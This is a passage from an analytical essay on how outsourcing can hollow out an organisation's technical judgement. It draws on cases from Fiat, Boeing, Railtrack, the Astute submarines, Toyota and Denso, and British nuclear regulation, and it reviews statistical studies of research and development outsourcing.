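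Fiat lost detailed knowledge of components, and with it the ability to specify what it wanted from them. It gave suppliers vague and incomplete specifications early in a project, so parts had to be changed once engineers tried to make them work together, which cost money and delayed the car. Sometimes it asked for a component that performed better than the car needed. It also had difficulty checking suppliers' costs and quality. One manager told Zirpoli and Becker in 2006 that someone who has never designed a component will find it very hard to understand its "subtle interactions with the rest of the vehicle".

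The managers came to this view gradually, as projects kept missing their targets. By the early 2000s Fiat's market share was falling, its range was shrinking, and other manufacturers were opening up new parts of the market. In 2004 it came close to bankruptcy. Bringing the design work back was the obvious remedy, but another manager explained that the company had "no money and no time". Fiat had found it easy to outsource the work a piece at a time, but would have had to hire whole engineering teams to take it back.

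In 2005, under a new chief executive and a new chief technology officer, Fiat found a cheaper way to recover some of the knowledge. It rated each component on how much it affected the qualities that customers care about and how strongly it interacted with the rest of the car. Suspension scored high on both, so Fiat designed it in-house. Brakes mattered to customers but were fairly self-contained, so a supplier could design them to a very detailed specification. Safety systems interacted with much of the car, and Fiat designed them jointly with a supplier. Air conditioning scored low on both, so broad instructions to the supplier were enough.

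Fiat still could not afford to do all the important design work on every car, so it chose one model in each market segment as a template and designed that model's main systems itself. Suppliers could then do most of the work on later models in the segment, called derivatives, by adapting Fiat's designs. Fiat also began paying some suppliers specifically to teach its engineers. Zirpoli and Becker argue that doing the work occasionally can be enough to keep a skill, which would make absorptive capacity much cheaper to maintain than the earlier theory might suggest.

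The evidence that this worked is weaker than it looks. Zirpoli and Becker report that the Fiat Bravo took 18 months to develop, eight months less than the Stilo, which served as its template. But the Stilo went on sale in 2001, four years before Fiat adopted the new system, so Fiat can hardly have planned it as a learning exercise. Adapting an existing car should also take less time than developing a new one. Zirpoli and Becker's spending figures come from a presentation Fiat gave to investors. Their interviews are better evidence that engineers learned something, although people who have just reorganised a company tend to view the result favourably.

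The main rival explanation is poor coordination, but even with better coordination, Fiat's staff would still not have known what to ask for. Zirpoli and Becker acknowledge that much of the literature blames failures of this kind on the difficulty of managing many outside parties, which would mean Fiat needed better meetings, contracts and software more than it needed engineers who understood dashboards. Yet Fiat had already followed much of the usual advice by bringing suppliers in earlier and treating them as strategic partners, and the specifications were still vague.

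Internal politics may also have played a part. Whitford and Zirpoli's draft about Fiat's reorganisation, *The (vertical) network firm as a political coalition* (2009), revived the idea of a firm as a set of groups that bargain with one another. The purchasing department's hold over suppliers fits that idea. Even an expert component unit would have achieved less than it should if another department kept choosing the cheaper bid.

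I think the loss of component knowledge explains most of the vague specifications and the redesign that followed, but less of Fiat's near-bankruptcy. Slow and expensive development made it harder for Fiat to replace its ageing cars, but a company can also end up with an old range if it misreads the market or spends too little on new models.

### Boeing

In 2003 Boeing was planning the 7E7 airliner, which it later renamed the 787 Dreamliner. It already outsourced about 64% of the work on its aircraft by value, and engines made up about half of that, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). Boeing had long bought engines from specialists, but it now wanted suppliers to design large sections of the 7E7 as well as build them, and to deliver them nearly ready for assembly.

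Boeing did this partly because its partners would pay some of the development cost in return for a share of the work, at a time when the airline business was doing badly. Boeing also sold 70% of its products abroad, and some foreign customers wanted work for their own industries as a condition of buying. Finally, it expected digital design and simpler parts to save labour. Its head of engineering estimated that the new aircraft would need half as many engineers as the 777, Boeing's previous new airliner.

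John Hart-Smith, a Boeing engineer and an authority on joining aircraft structures, had already warned against outsourcing much more. He had worked for Douglas, the aircraft maker that Boeing acquired when it bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. In *Out-sourced Profits*, a paper for an internal symposium, Hart-Smith (2001) argued that Douglas had ruined itself by outsourcing too much of the DC-10 airliner. He wrote that subcontractors made all the profit on the DC-10 while Douglas paid for the overruns.

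Much of the paper is about misleading accounts. To illustrate Hart-Smith's argument with invented figures, suppose Boeing can make a panel for $100 and a supplier offers it for $90. Boeing then spends $15 on a more detailed contract, transport and inspectors at the supplier's factory, so the panel costs $105. But the accounts charge the $15 as overhead to whatever work remains in-house. The supplier seems to have saved Boeing $10, while Boeing's own factory looks more expensive than before, which strengthens the case for outsourcing more work. The cabinet company's accounts had a different fault, which was that they left out the value of its designers' judgement.

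Hart-Smith also attacked a popular measure of performance, return on net assets, which divides profit by the value of what a company owns. A company that earns $10 million on assets of $100 million has a return of 10%. If it sells half its plant and its profit falls to $7 million, its return rises to 14%. Managers can therefore improve this measure by shrinking the company and its profit. Hart-Smith preferred finding work for idle machines, even outside the aircraft business, to selling them and losing the people who knew how to use them.

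Only part of Hart-Smith's argument concerns technical judgement, but that part anticipates what happened at Fiat. A specification for a supplier has to be more complete than one for a company's own factory, where people can correct omissions as they go. Hart-Smith asked where anyone would learn to write such specifications if Boeing no longer did the work. He recommended keeping enough manufacturing in-house for future engineers to learn from. He also thought that without on-site help from Boeing, the programme could perform no better than its least capable supplier.

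He did not oppose outsourcing as such. He accepted that engines and electronics should come from specialists with several customers, and he praised Airbus for concentrating similar work at a few well-equipped factories. He worried most about companies that divided the work before they knew how the parts would go together. Sections that met their drawings could still fail to fit, because each maker had used up the permitted error.

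Engineers and managers at the symposium received the paper well, and copies soon spread through the company and to its unions. The Seattle Times reported that one business academic thought the argument basically sound, while an analyst at Deutsche Bank called it "more of a rant than anything". A Boeing vice-president replied that the company would keep its "core intellectual capabilities" and its ability to integrate large systems. Hart-Smith also thought Boeing needed that ability, but the two men disagreed about whether Boeing could keep it without doing more of the underlying work itself.

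Hart-Smith claimed that the DC-10's suppliers took all the profit, but he gave no detailed accounts to support this. Competition from the very similar Lockheed TriStar would have hurt Douglas whether or not it had outsourced the parts.

Boeing planned to put the 787 into service in 2008, but the first airline did not receive one until September 2011. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, an academic analysis of the programme, describes it as the most delayed in Boeing's history. The trouble became obvious in 2007, when major sections that Boeing had expected to be nearly complete reached the assembly line unfinished. Boeing's own workers had to finish the suppliers' work, often without the right parts or records.

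The ability Boeing had lost is harder to identify. It had developed the 777 in the 1990s and still employed many excellent engineers, including Hart-Smith, who was working on the structure of the new aircraft. The unfinished sections suggest a narrower failure, in which Boeing could not tell early enough which suppliers were in trouble or how serious the trouble was. Better-informed supervisors might have noticed sooner, but even an expert can miss problems in a factory she hasn't been sent to visit.

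Several other explanations are plausible. The 787 was the first large airliner with a fuselage made largely of carbon-fibre composite, and it also had new electrical systems, so it might have been late even with all the work done in-house. Boeing's partners were spread across several countries, and the company had left many of them to manage their own subcontractors. In *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, a Los Angeles Times columnist also blamed Boeing's leadership after the merger with McDonnell Douglas for seeming to value short-term profit above engineering expertise.

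Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared outsourcing at Embraer, Bombardier, Airbus and Boeing, and found results ranging from great success to severe delays and loss of quality. Embraer had pioneered the practice, so large-scale outsourcing does not by itself ruin an aircraft programme. The comparison can't isolate the effect of competence, however, because Embraer was building smaller and less novel aircraft than Boeing's 787.

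Boeing first responded by taking over some of the work. In 2009 it bought the South Carolina factory where the supplier Vought made rear fuselage sections for the 787. Hart-Smith had predicted such purchases, writing that an integrator cannot let the only supplier of an essential part fail and will probably buy it. The purchase gave Boeing both authority over the factory's managers and access to its skilled workers, so it does not show whether Boeing had lacked control or knowledge.

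Boeing's more expensive purchase was Spirit AeroSystems, which made fuselages for the 737 and large structures for the 787. Boeing had owned the business until 2005 and sold it to reduce costs, according to DW's *Boeing to acquire subcontractor Spirit for $4.7 billion* (2024). Hart-Smith's paper had used its factory in Wichita, Kansas, as a good example. Wichita used to send 737 fuselages to Seattle in three pieces, which never quite lined up. Boeing solved the problem by redesigning the joints and having Wichita complete the whole fuselage. Boeing owned both sites at the time, so it could change the design and move the work without renegotiating a contract.

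Boeing (2024) announced that it would buy Spirit for about $4.7 billion in Boeing stock, or about $8.3 billion including debt. Seventeen months later, on 8 December 2025, Boeing (2025) reported that it had closed the deal and was taking on about 15,000 people at five sites. It said the purchase would improve safety and quality and make its supply of parts more stable.

Boeing could take back only part of Spirit, because since 2005 the supplier had found other customers, including Boeing's main competitor, Airbus. Airbus took over the factories that served its own aircraft, along with more than 4,000 staff (Airbus, 2025). The American competition regulator, the FTC (2026), had alleged that if Boeing owned all of Spirit, it could raise Airbus's costs or give it worse parts. The FTC's final order required Boeing to sell significant Spirit assets and to keep supplying rival makers of military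 aircraft.

Boeing's purchase of Spirit is weaker evidence of hollowing out than its price suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Boeing, Airbus Complete Deal to Split Spirit Aerosystems Assets* (2025) connected the purchase with Boeing's efforts to restore quality standards, and Spirit had delivered faulty work. But when a panel blew out of a 737 in flight in January 2024, investigators found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's own factory had removed the panel to repair rivets on a Spirit fuselage and had not put the bolts back. Spirit's poor work made the repair necessary, but Boeing was at fault for the missing bolts and paperwork, which owning Spirit would not have prevented.

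Lost competence probably explains a moderate share of the Boeing 787's delays, but a smaller share than it explains of Fiat's vague specifications. Boeing's clearest failure was in supervising its suppliers. It had planned to use far fewer engineers, then discovered how much engineering the suppliers still needed from it.

### Railtrack

When the British government broke up British Rail, the state railway, in the mid-1990s, it gave Railtrack the track, signals and stations, but not most of the people who understood them. Engineering contractors bought the units that maintained and renewed this infrastructure, and AEA Technology, another private company, bought the research division. Ministers, rather than Railtrack's managers, chose this structure because they wanted private investment and hoped that contractors would compete to do the work for less. Railtrack kept some engineers but depended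 on contractors to tell it what condition its track was in.

On 17 October 2000, an express train derailed at about 115 miles an hour near Hatfield, north of London, killing four people and injuring more than 70. A rail had shattered under the train because the pressure of passing wheels had gradually filled it with fine cracks, a form of metal fatigue called gauge corner cracking. People at both Railtrack and the contractor had known for months that the rail needed replacing. A new one was lying beside the track, but trains were still running over the old rail at full speed.

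*Train Derailment at Hatfield* (2006), the final report of the board that oversaw the official investigation, identified two underlying causes. The maintenance contractor, Balfour Beatty, had not managed the inspection and maintenance of the rail effectively, and Railtrack had failed to manage the contractor's work effectively. In 2005 a court fined Balfour Beatty and Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, for breaking safety law.

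Somebody had recognised that the rail was bad and ordered another, so a lack of experts does not fully explain why Railtrack missed the danger. Responsibility for inspecting the rail, replacing it and closing the line to do the work was divided among several companies, and Railtrack had to compensate train operators when it disrupted their services. Those arrangements could delay a repair even if everyone involved was competent. Nobody had enough knowledge and authority to make trains slow down until the new rail was in place.

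Railtrack's response in the weeks after the accident is better evidence of lost judgement. It did not know how many other rails were in a similar state, or which of their cracks were dangerous, so it imposed emergency speed limits at hundreds of places and disrupted train services across the country for months. Any railway would have been cautious after four deaths, and engineers everywhere still had a lot to learn about this kind of cracking. But a company with good records and its own specialists could have found the worst rails and lifted the other restrictions sooner.

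Repairs and compensation badly damaged Railtrack's finances, and the rising cost of upgrading the main line between London and Glasgow strained them further. The government put the company into administration, a form of insolvency, in October 2001. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the network a year later. In 2003 it announced that it would bring all routine maintenance in-house, and it completed the change in 2004, taking on thousands of contractors' employees.

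Network Rail wanted more consistent standards and tighter control of costs. Maintenance, unlike other outsourced work, was also a source of knowledge about the track. The people who walk along a line, tighten its fastenings and measure its rails are the ones who know its condition, and a company that employs them gets this knowledge in the course of ordinary work. Network Rail continued to use contractors for large renewal projects, where it was easier to describe the job in advance and check the result.

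Poor contracts and divided responsibility probably explain the derailment better than lost competence does, but lost competence better explains why one broken rail led to months of disruption. Network Rail could take on the maintenance workers within about a year because those workers were still working on the same tracks. Rebuilding the research division would have been harder, since its people had spent several years in another business and some had left the industry.

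### The Astute submarines

Railtrack's contractors still had people who knew how to maintain track. Britain's Astute submarine programme had a more serious problem, because expertise had declined at both the contractor and the Ministry of Defence. Britain had done most of the design work on its Vanguard nuclear missile submarines in the 1980s. It then started no major submarine design for years, and experienced designers retired or found other work. Meanwhile, the Ministry had decided to leave more of the design to industry and supervise it less closely. It cut its own technical staff, expecting to save money and shift more of the risk to the contractor.

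In March 1997 Britain's Ministry of Defence ordered three Astute-class submarines from GEC-Marconi, whose parent owned the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. The business became part of BAE Systems in 1999. *Learning from Experience, Volume III* (2011), by John Schank and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined what went wrong. It found that the builder had lost much of its ability to design submarines, and that the ministry no longer had enough expertise to see how serious this was. The shipyard lost its ability through a lack of orders rather than outsourcing. The ministry's loss was closer to hollowing out, because it had chosen to depend on a contractor's judgement and had given up much of its own.

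The problem emerged as the design fell further behind schedule. The shipyard had adopted unfamiliar three-dimensional design software and had trouble producing drawings in time for the people building the submarine. By 2002 the programme was years late and well over budget. In 2003 the ministry agreed to contribute about £430 million more, and BAE accepted a loss of £250 million.

Neither side could rebuild its expertise quickly enough alone, so they turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder that had stayed in practice because the US Navy had kept ordering new designs. With the American government's approval, Electric Boat sent experienced designers and managers to help with the software, detailed design and construction planning. An Electric Boat employee later managed the Astute project for BAE. The ministry also supervised the work more closely. HMS Astute joined the Royal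 Navy in 2010, about five years later than planned.

The contract made matters worse. The ministry had agreed a maximum price for the first submarines before the design was complete, and both sides had assumed that Astute would be a fairly modest development of an earlier class, but it turned out to be largely new. The new software would have caused some delay even at a shipyard with plenty of experienced people, and the two changes of ownership probably added to it.

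Even so, lost competence explains more here than in the other three cases. A ministry with more submarine engineers might well have questioned the price and the assumption that the design was nearly ready. The software problems eased once people who had used similar tools on American submarines came to help. The extra money and the new contract came at about the same time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed, but money alone could not have produced experienced designers in 2003. They had to come from abroad because too few people in Britain had recently designed a submarine.

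## Case histories of organisations that outsourced and kept their competence

Electric Boat could rescue the Astute programme because steady orders had kept its designers in practice. A firm that outsources a part loses that practice, but some firms have kept or rebuilt their expertise by paying people to study, test or even make things the firms could have bought.

### Jet engine controls

A jet engine's control system regulates fuel flow so that the engine produces the thrust the pilot wants without overheating or stalling. Older systems did this with hydraulics, springs and cams. In the early 1980s, full authority digital engine control (FADEC) began to replace them. It used a computer to take readings from around the engine and adjust it continuously. The control system therefore became largely electronic, and engine makers had no special advantage in electronics.

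Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, followed one bought-in system, the engine control system, through this change of technology to ask why firms "know more than they make". Prencipe (2000) had already studied the same system in *Breadth and Depth of Technological Capabilities*, using qualitative and quantitative evidence. He found that engine makers understood how the control system fitted into the engine and had also deepened their knowledge of the control system's components. They needed that knowledge to specify, assess, test and integrate components that other firms produced.

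A supplier might offer a control computer that responds twice as fast. The buyer can tell from the drawings whether it fits the old mounting and plugs. To judge whether the extra speed is worth paying for, the buyer also needs to know how quickly the fuel valve can move and how the turbine then behaves, and the supplier may know little about either.

Brusoni and colleagues gave two reasons for keeping this surplus knowledge. The technologies in a product improve at different rates, so one part can hold back the rest, and parts affect one another in ways that nobody predicted. Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, illustrated uneven progress with the laptop of the day, which had enough computing power for a trip to the moon and a battery that barely lasted across the Atlantic. They used the two reasons to sort industries by how closely the firm at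 the centre needs to be involved:

| | Parts interact predictably | Parts interact unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| **Component technology changes slowly** | Ordinary purchasing is enough (trolleys) | A central firm with wide knowledge coordinates specialists (cars) |
| **Component technology changes quickly** | A central firm with wide knowledge coordinates specialists (medicines) | One firm does most of the work or ties its suppliers closely to it (mobile phone systems) |

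On this view, the defenders of modularity are right about trolleys. Brusoni and Prencipe also wrote that carmakers keep in-house capabilities in every component whose production they have fully outsourced. Fiat was an exception at the time because it had nobody who could design most of the systems it bought.

Their most useful example is Fujitsu's hard disk business, which Chesbrough and Kusunoki had described in 1999. For some years, disk drive makers could buy the main components separately and combine them through standard interfaces, and Fujitsu relied on suppliers as heavily as its competitors did. The industry then adopted the magneto-resistive head, a new type of sensor for reading the disk, and the components no longer fitted together in the old way. Fujitsu, which had kept funding research on materials, components and the drive as a whole, coped best. Competitors that had given up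 such knowledge could not coordinate the redesign, a predicament Chesbrough and Kusunoki called a "modularity trap".

Such a change is a nearly ideal test of whether a thinly staffed buyer can recover when interfaces become obsolete, and the result supports the critics of outsourcing. But Fujitsu was a large computer company and may have had other advantages over its competitors.

Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, disputes part of the history in the engine study. Brusoni and colleagues held that digital controls had loosened the ties between firms in the early 1980s, because engines and controls were by then changing at similar rates or interacting more predictably. Mukai replied that electronic controls had been arriving gradually during the period Brusoni and colleagues classed as mechanical. He also found that engines advanced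 in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and engines again in the 1990s.

This objection weakens their explanation of the looser ties more than their case for surplus knowledge. If one part of a product keeps changing faster than the other, a firm has even more reason to understand both. That knowledge may also be getting more expensive, since Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025) report that aircraft engine technology has become more complex and interdependent.

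The larger gap in the evidence is that engine makers may have kept more expertise than they needed. They must also show aviation regulators that the whole engine is safe, including its controls, so they might have employed control engineers whatever they thought of their suppliers.

### Toyota and Denso

Toyota began with little knowledge of electronics and had to acquire it. It bought most of its electrical parts from Denso, a division it had spun off in 1949. Toyota's rule was to have two suppliers for every part, but it bought several parts from Denso alone. This worked well for starters and other parts that bolt on, but less well once electronics ran the brakes and the fuel injection, because Denso understood those systems far better than Toyota did.

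*Keiretsu, Governance, and Learning* (Ahmadjian and Lincoln, 2000), a working paper that became a journal article in 2001, describes how Toyota responded. A keiretsu is a group of Japanese companies that own shares in one another and trade together for decades. Ahmadjian and Lincoln interviewed managers at nine companies, including Toyota and Denso, mostly between 1994 and 1997, and checked the accounts against the Japanese business press.

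Toyota's ignorance was expensive because of how Japanese carmakers set prices. They rarely fixed prices in written contracts. Instead, the carmaker announced twice a year how far it wanted prices to fall, then bargained over each part using its own detailed estimate of the supplier's costs. Toyota could make these estimates for most parts, but it found Denso's prices for electronics increasingly hard to evaluate and suspected that Denso was withholding cost information.

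In 1988 Toyota opened an electronics plant at Hirose. During construction, one manager told a newspaper, "Now we will really be able to push them to lower prices." Toyota recruited electrical engineers from universities and, unusually for a big Japanese company, from other employers in mid-career. By the time of the study, electrical engineers made up 10% of its engineers and 30% of its new engineering recruits.

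Bargaining was only one reason for carmakers to move into electronics. A research institute at Japan's trade ministry thought they also wanted "parts evaluation capability", which included judging how far a part could be improved in future. Toyota's engineers told Ahmadjian and Lincoln that their discussions with Denso had improved since they started learning electronics. Before that, Toyota's people had sometimes asked naive questions.

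Toyota could have bought a controlling stake in Denso, as it did with the small-car maker Daihatsu. It wanted Daihatsu mainly for access to the Chinese market, which it could acquire along with the shares. In electronics, Toyota wanted its own engineers to understand the technology, and managers believed the engineers would learn only by doing the work. Managers also expected other carmakers to avoid Denso if Toyota controlled it, and Toyota benefited from what Denso learned from those customers.

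Ahmadjian and Lincoln's figures for Denso's share of Toyota's supply, in per cent, fit this account only in part:

| Part | 1984 | 1987 | 1990 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Electronic fuel injection | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Antilock brakes | no data | 100 | 71 | 48 |
| Traction control | no data | no data | 67 | 56 |
| Speedometer | 80 | 68 | 61 | 61 |

Denso lost its dominance in antilock brakes soon after Hirose opened. But most of its loss in speedometers came earlier, and it kept all the electronic fuel injection business, a complex system closely tied to the engine. The figures do not show how much of what Denso did not supply was made by Toyota itself, although Toyota's managers said the company had become its own second source of electronics.

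Engineers at Hirose said in 1997 that Toyota might reduce or close some of the operation after mastering the technology. One explained, "If Toyota totally understands a process it will spin it off and outsource it." Outsourcing at that point makes sense if the aim was to learn, but in a fast-changing field the knowledge would soon be out of date. Denso's managers had already said that Toyota was learning today's electronics while Denso developed tomorrow's.

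The evidence that Toyota became a better judge of Denso's work comes mainly from Toyota. Nobody compared the prices it negotiated, or the faults it caught, before and after 1988. Toyota also built its own expertise because it hoped to enter telecommunications and resented the help Denso had given Chrysler with a rival small car. Ahmadjian and Lincoln thought Toyota was perhaps the only Japanese carmaker that could afford to build such expertise alone. Fiat's managers recognised a similar gap in their knowledge when the company was nearly bankrupt and could not afford to close it.

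### The intelligent customer on a nuclear site

Toyota noticed its own ignorance, but a firm that is losing its judgement may not notice the loss. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) checks for this loss at companies that run nuclear sites. It expects each site licensee to be an intelligent customer, a buyer with enough in-house expertise to specify, oversee and accept or reject outside technical work. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) explains how inspectors should assess this. The legal backing comes from the site licence conditions, one of which requires adequate staff and control over any reorganisation that might affect safety.

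The licensee may hire contractors for much of its work but cannot pass on its responsibility for safety. It has to keep what ONR calls a core safety capability, meaning enough competent people to control and oversee safety at all times. These people include its intelligent customers, some operators and managers, and a "design authority", the staff who know the plant's design well enough to keep it safe throughout its life. The company that designed the plant does not count towards this capability, however long it stays involved. For a new plant, the designer initially holds much of the knowledge, and the licensee needs a plan for acquiring it.

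When contractors write a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, ONR asks that the licensee's staff be able to tell whether the method was suitable and the data and assumptions were right. The staff must also understand the limits of the analysis and be able to challenge it, but they do not need to be able to carry out the detailed analysis themselves.

ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement, but does not require it. A licensee can also count staff on loan from its parent company, or "embedded contractors" whom it trains and manages like its own employees. If it does, it must show that these workers will not all leave together without replacements.

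Licensees demonstrate their capability partly through a nuclear baseline, a record of the posts and skills they need for safety. The industry's own guide, the Nuclear Institute's *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), lists sorting core from outsourced capability among the first steps in drawing up a baseline. ONR also expects licensees to have a policy on what to make and what to buy, which commercial advantage must not override, and to regularly analyse their vulnerabilities, such as skills that only one person has and contractors that would be hard to replace. At the cabinet company, such an analysis would have shown the dependence on the last two compressor engineers well before they retired. ONR treats the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and expects it to examine any plan to outsource important safety work or greatly reduce the core staff.

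Inspectors then look at particular contracts. They ask how the licensee knew it needed outside expertise, where the specification came from, how it judged the technical quality of the bids, and why it chose that contractor. They also ask how it monitored the work and decided the result was good enough. The licensee's own people should be able to take the lead in presenting the safety case to the regulator.

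A company could keep perfect records of its intelligent customers while their knowledge went out of date. Inspectors rely on explanations and documents and have no test as direct as planting a fault, though an employee who has to defend a safety case to specialists will find it hard to hide that she doesn't understand it. ONR doesn't compare accident rates to show that the system works, but it says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to several events, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion and problems in building nuclear power stations at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland.

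### What they kept and the others lacked

Employing researchers only weakly distinguishes these organisations from the ones that lost competence, since Fiat had two research centres and Boeing had many excellent engineers. The engine makers and Toyota had specialists in the same technologies they were buying, whereas Fiat's specialists were mostly in what it still designed, such as engines and bodywork. British Rail's research division had gone to another company rather than to Railtrack, and the Ministry of Defence had cut the staff who might have questioned the submarine design.

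Testing and prototype work seem to matter more, because they keep people in practice and expose them to the supplier's mistakes. Engine makers tested the components they bought, and Toyota designed and made some of its own. Railtrack left most inspection to the contractors whose work it was supposed to check. Boeing tested its finished aircraft thoroughly, but those tests could not show in advance that suppliers would deliver major sections unfinished.

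Toyota could check Denso's prices against a second source. The Ministry of Defence had only one submarine yard, so it had to go abroad for a second opinion. Nuclear licensees often have no real alternative to a specialist contractor, so ONR asks them what they would do if the contract ended. Even a buyer with several suppliers has to know what to ask of them. Fiat pressed its suppliers on price, but that did not make its specifications any less vague.

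Fiat and Boeing kept formal authority over the design of the whole product, and Railtrack could slow down any train on its network, but none of them had enough knowledge in the right place to use that authority well. Fiat's component unit had a little knowledge but lacked authority, because purchasing managers could overrule it. ONR tries to avoid this by expecting licensees to formally appoint technical and safety experts as intelligent customers in their procurement procedures. The best protection seems to be regular technical work on the bought part by people who can reject it.

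### What case histories can show

That conclusion rests on a handful of organisations. Case histories are useful for showing how a loss happens, because a researcher can trace the steps and interview the people involved, as Zirpoli and Becker did at Fiat. A single case can also refute a general claim. Toyota bought about 70% of its components from other companies and still learned electronics, so heavy outsourcing does not always leave a firm permanently ignorant.

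A case seldom isolates one cause, and people tend to explain past events in ways that fit the outcome. Mukai disputes the engine study's account of the order of events, even though the industry is well documented.

Cases also cannot show how often outsourcing destroys a firm's judgement. People write about Railtrack because of the Hatfield crash and about Toyota because it was so successful, but rarely about a firm that outsourced its design work and carried on much as before.

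An invented example shows how misleading it can be to study only failures. Suppose 1,000 firms outsource their design work, and 900 of them dismiss their engineers while 100 keep them. Suppose also that keeping engineers makes no difference, and 5% of each group get into serious trouble. Then 45 firms without engineers fail, and five firms with them do. Somebody who studied all 50 failures would find that 90% had dismissed their engineers, and might well blame the dismissals. They would see the mistake only after counting the 855 firms that had also dismissed their engineers and were doing fine.

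## Statistical studies of firms that outsource research and development

Surveys of thousands of firms include those that outsourced their research and carried on much as before, which case histories miss. The surveys record what each firm spent and sold, but not whether its engineers can still recognize a bad compressor. Most researchers have therefore looked for signs of lost competence in things that are easier to count, such as new products.

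### The German inverted U

Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, asked whether German firms could outsource too much research. They gave three reasons to think so. Rivals can buy the same contractor's expertise, so it gives a firm no lasting advantage. A firm that does less research itself becomes worse at using what it buys, which is the reason closest to hollowing out. Contractors also take up managers' time. Grimpe and Kaiser expected the benefits of specialist help to outweigh these drawbacks at first, but not as outsourcing increased, so innovation would rise, level off and then fall in an inverted U.

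Grimpe and Kaiser used three rounds of a German government survey, from 2001, 2005 and 2009, covering manufacturers and service companies with at least five employees. The sample contained 4,564 observations of 3,966 firms, and the firms had outsourced some research in about a third of those observations. Grimpe and Kaiser measured outsourcing as spending on outside research divided by sales, and innovation as the share of sales that came from products new to the market. Many firms had no such products, so they used a tobit model, a kind of regression for outcomes that are often zero. They also controlled for size, age, industry, exports and staff education, among other things.

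For a firm with no research of its own, the part of their equation that depends on outsourcing is:

0.985x − 0.567x²

Here x is outside research as a fraction of sales. The first term is the benefit, and the second is a loss that grows faster. The curve peaks where x is 0.985 ÷ (2 × 0.567), or 0.87. A firm would therefore have to spend 87% of its sales on outside research before further spending did harm. It would have to spend about 175% of its sales before it was worse off than if it had outsourced nothing.

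Hardly any firm came close to the turning point of 87%. Among firms that outsourced research, nine in ten spent no more than 4% of their sales on it, and 99 in 100 spent no more than 38%. Only about 15 observations were above 38%, and presumably fewer were above 87%. Grimpe and Kaiser acknowledged that firms rarely reach the turning point, and suggested that most behave rationally and stop before it. So for nearly every firm they surveyed, more outsourcing went with more innovation. Yet *Learning from R&D outsourcing vs. learning by R&D outsourcing* (Un and Rodríguez, 2018) cites Grimpe and Kaiser's study among those that find outsourcing bad for innovation.

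The downturn may not exist, because an equation with a squared term can produce one from diminishing returns alone. Suppose firms gain 1 from spending 1 on outside research, 2 from spending 4 and 3 from spending 9. Each extra unit of spending helps less than the one before, but none does harm. If a researcher has data only on firms that spend 4 or less and fits this type of equation to their results, the curve peaks at 3.5. It predicts that a firm spending 9 will lose 3, when such a firm actually gains 3. The German figures are good evidence that the benefits of outsourcing shrink as firms do more of it, but they don't reliably show that outsourcing eventually causes losses.

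The location of the peak also depends on what else the equation includes. The peak is at 87% of sales in the version above and 64% in a version that allows for joint research with partners. In the simplest version, the published coefficients imply a peak at about 116%, so a firm would have to spend more than its total sales to reach it.

A firm that spends anything like this much on outside research is probably a young company with hardly any sales, such as a biotechnology start-up that pays a laboratory to run its first trials, rather than a hollowed-out manufacturer. The cabinet company might have sales of $100 million, no researchers of its own and a $2 million contract with an outside laboratory. It would score 0.02 and appear among the ordinary firms at the left of the graph, although it had outsourced all its research. Dividing by sales shows how large a firm's outside research is relative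 to its sales, but not whether it has replaced the firm's own research.

### What internal research adds

Grimpe and Kaiser expected firms with more research of their own to be able to outsource more before it hurt them. Their estimates point in that direction:

| Firm's own research | Outside research at the peak, as % of sales | Outside research at which the total effect turns negative, as % of sales |
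|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 175 |
| As much as the top 5% of firms | 90 | 180 |
| As much as the top 1% of firms | 96 | 192 |

They also found that internal research makes outsourcing more productive below the peak, where nearly all the firms are. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, but the effect is small. The average firm that outsourced research spent about 8% of its sales on internal research, which by the model's figures made its outsourced research only about 1% more productive than it would have been with no internal research. Even a firm that spent 70% of its sales on internal research would gain only about 10%.

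Absorptive capacity may matter more than this suggests, because spending is a crude measure of it. Two engineers with a test bench cost little but may greatly expand what their company can judge. Alternatively, many firms may contract out tasks so self-contained that using the results takes little expertise.

Working with partners made a much larger difference. The survey listed six kinds of research partner, including customers, suppliers and universities. The model implies that outside research was nearly 50% more productive for a firm that worked jointly with three of these kinds than for a firm that worked with none. Grimpe and Kaiser suggested that joint projects teach a firm how to choose and supervise contractors. If they are right, some of the learning that Cohen and Levinthal attributed to a firm's own research can come from doing research with others, though not from simply paying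 for a report. But firms that attract many partners may already be better at research.

Older evidence also supports the idea that a firm must do research to be a good buyer of it. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little was selling industrial investigations by 1886, so American manufacturers could buy research before most of them had laboratories. In *The Relationship Between Intrafirm and Contractual Forms of Industrial Research in American Manufacturing*, which covers the years from 1900 to 1940, David Mowery (1983) found that firms used contract laboratories mainly to supplement their own research rather than replace it. Firms without researchers were less able to make use of contract laboratories. This is evidence against the view that a firm can buy all the research it needs. However, Mowery studied a period when companies were building laboratories. A company that closes one after fifty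 years may keep some of what it learned there, at least for a while.

### Two ways of learning in Spanish firms

Un and Rodríguez thought researchers disagreed about outsourcing because they had mixed up two ways of using it. In "learning from" outsourcing, a firm puts the research it buys straight into a product. In "learning by" outsourcing, the firm's researchers combine the research it buys with their own.

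Un and Rodríguez predicted opposite curves for using bought research directly and for combining it with the firm's own. Direct use should help at first, by giving the firm access to specialists, but eventually do harm, as the firm loses its knowledge of the components and then of how they fit together. This is the inverted U again, and they explicitly attribute its downward half to hollowing out. Combining inside and outside research should follow an ordinary U. When a firm buys only a little research, its researchers and the supplier's hardly know each other, and neither group thinks it worth the trouble to learn how the other works. With more frequent contact, they should develop a shared understanding, and the combination should start to produce new products.

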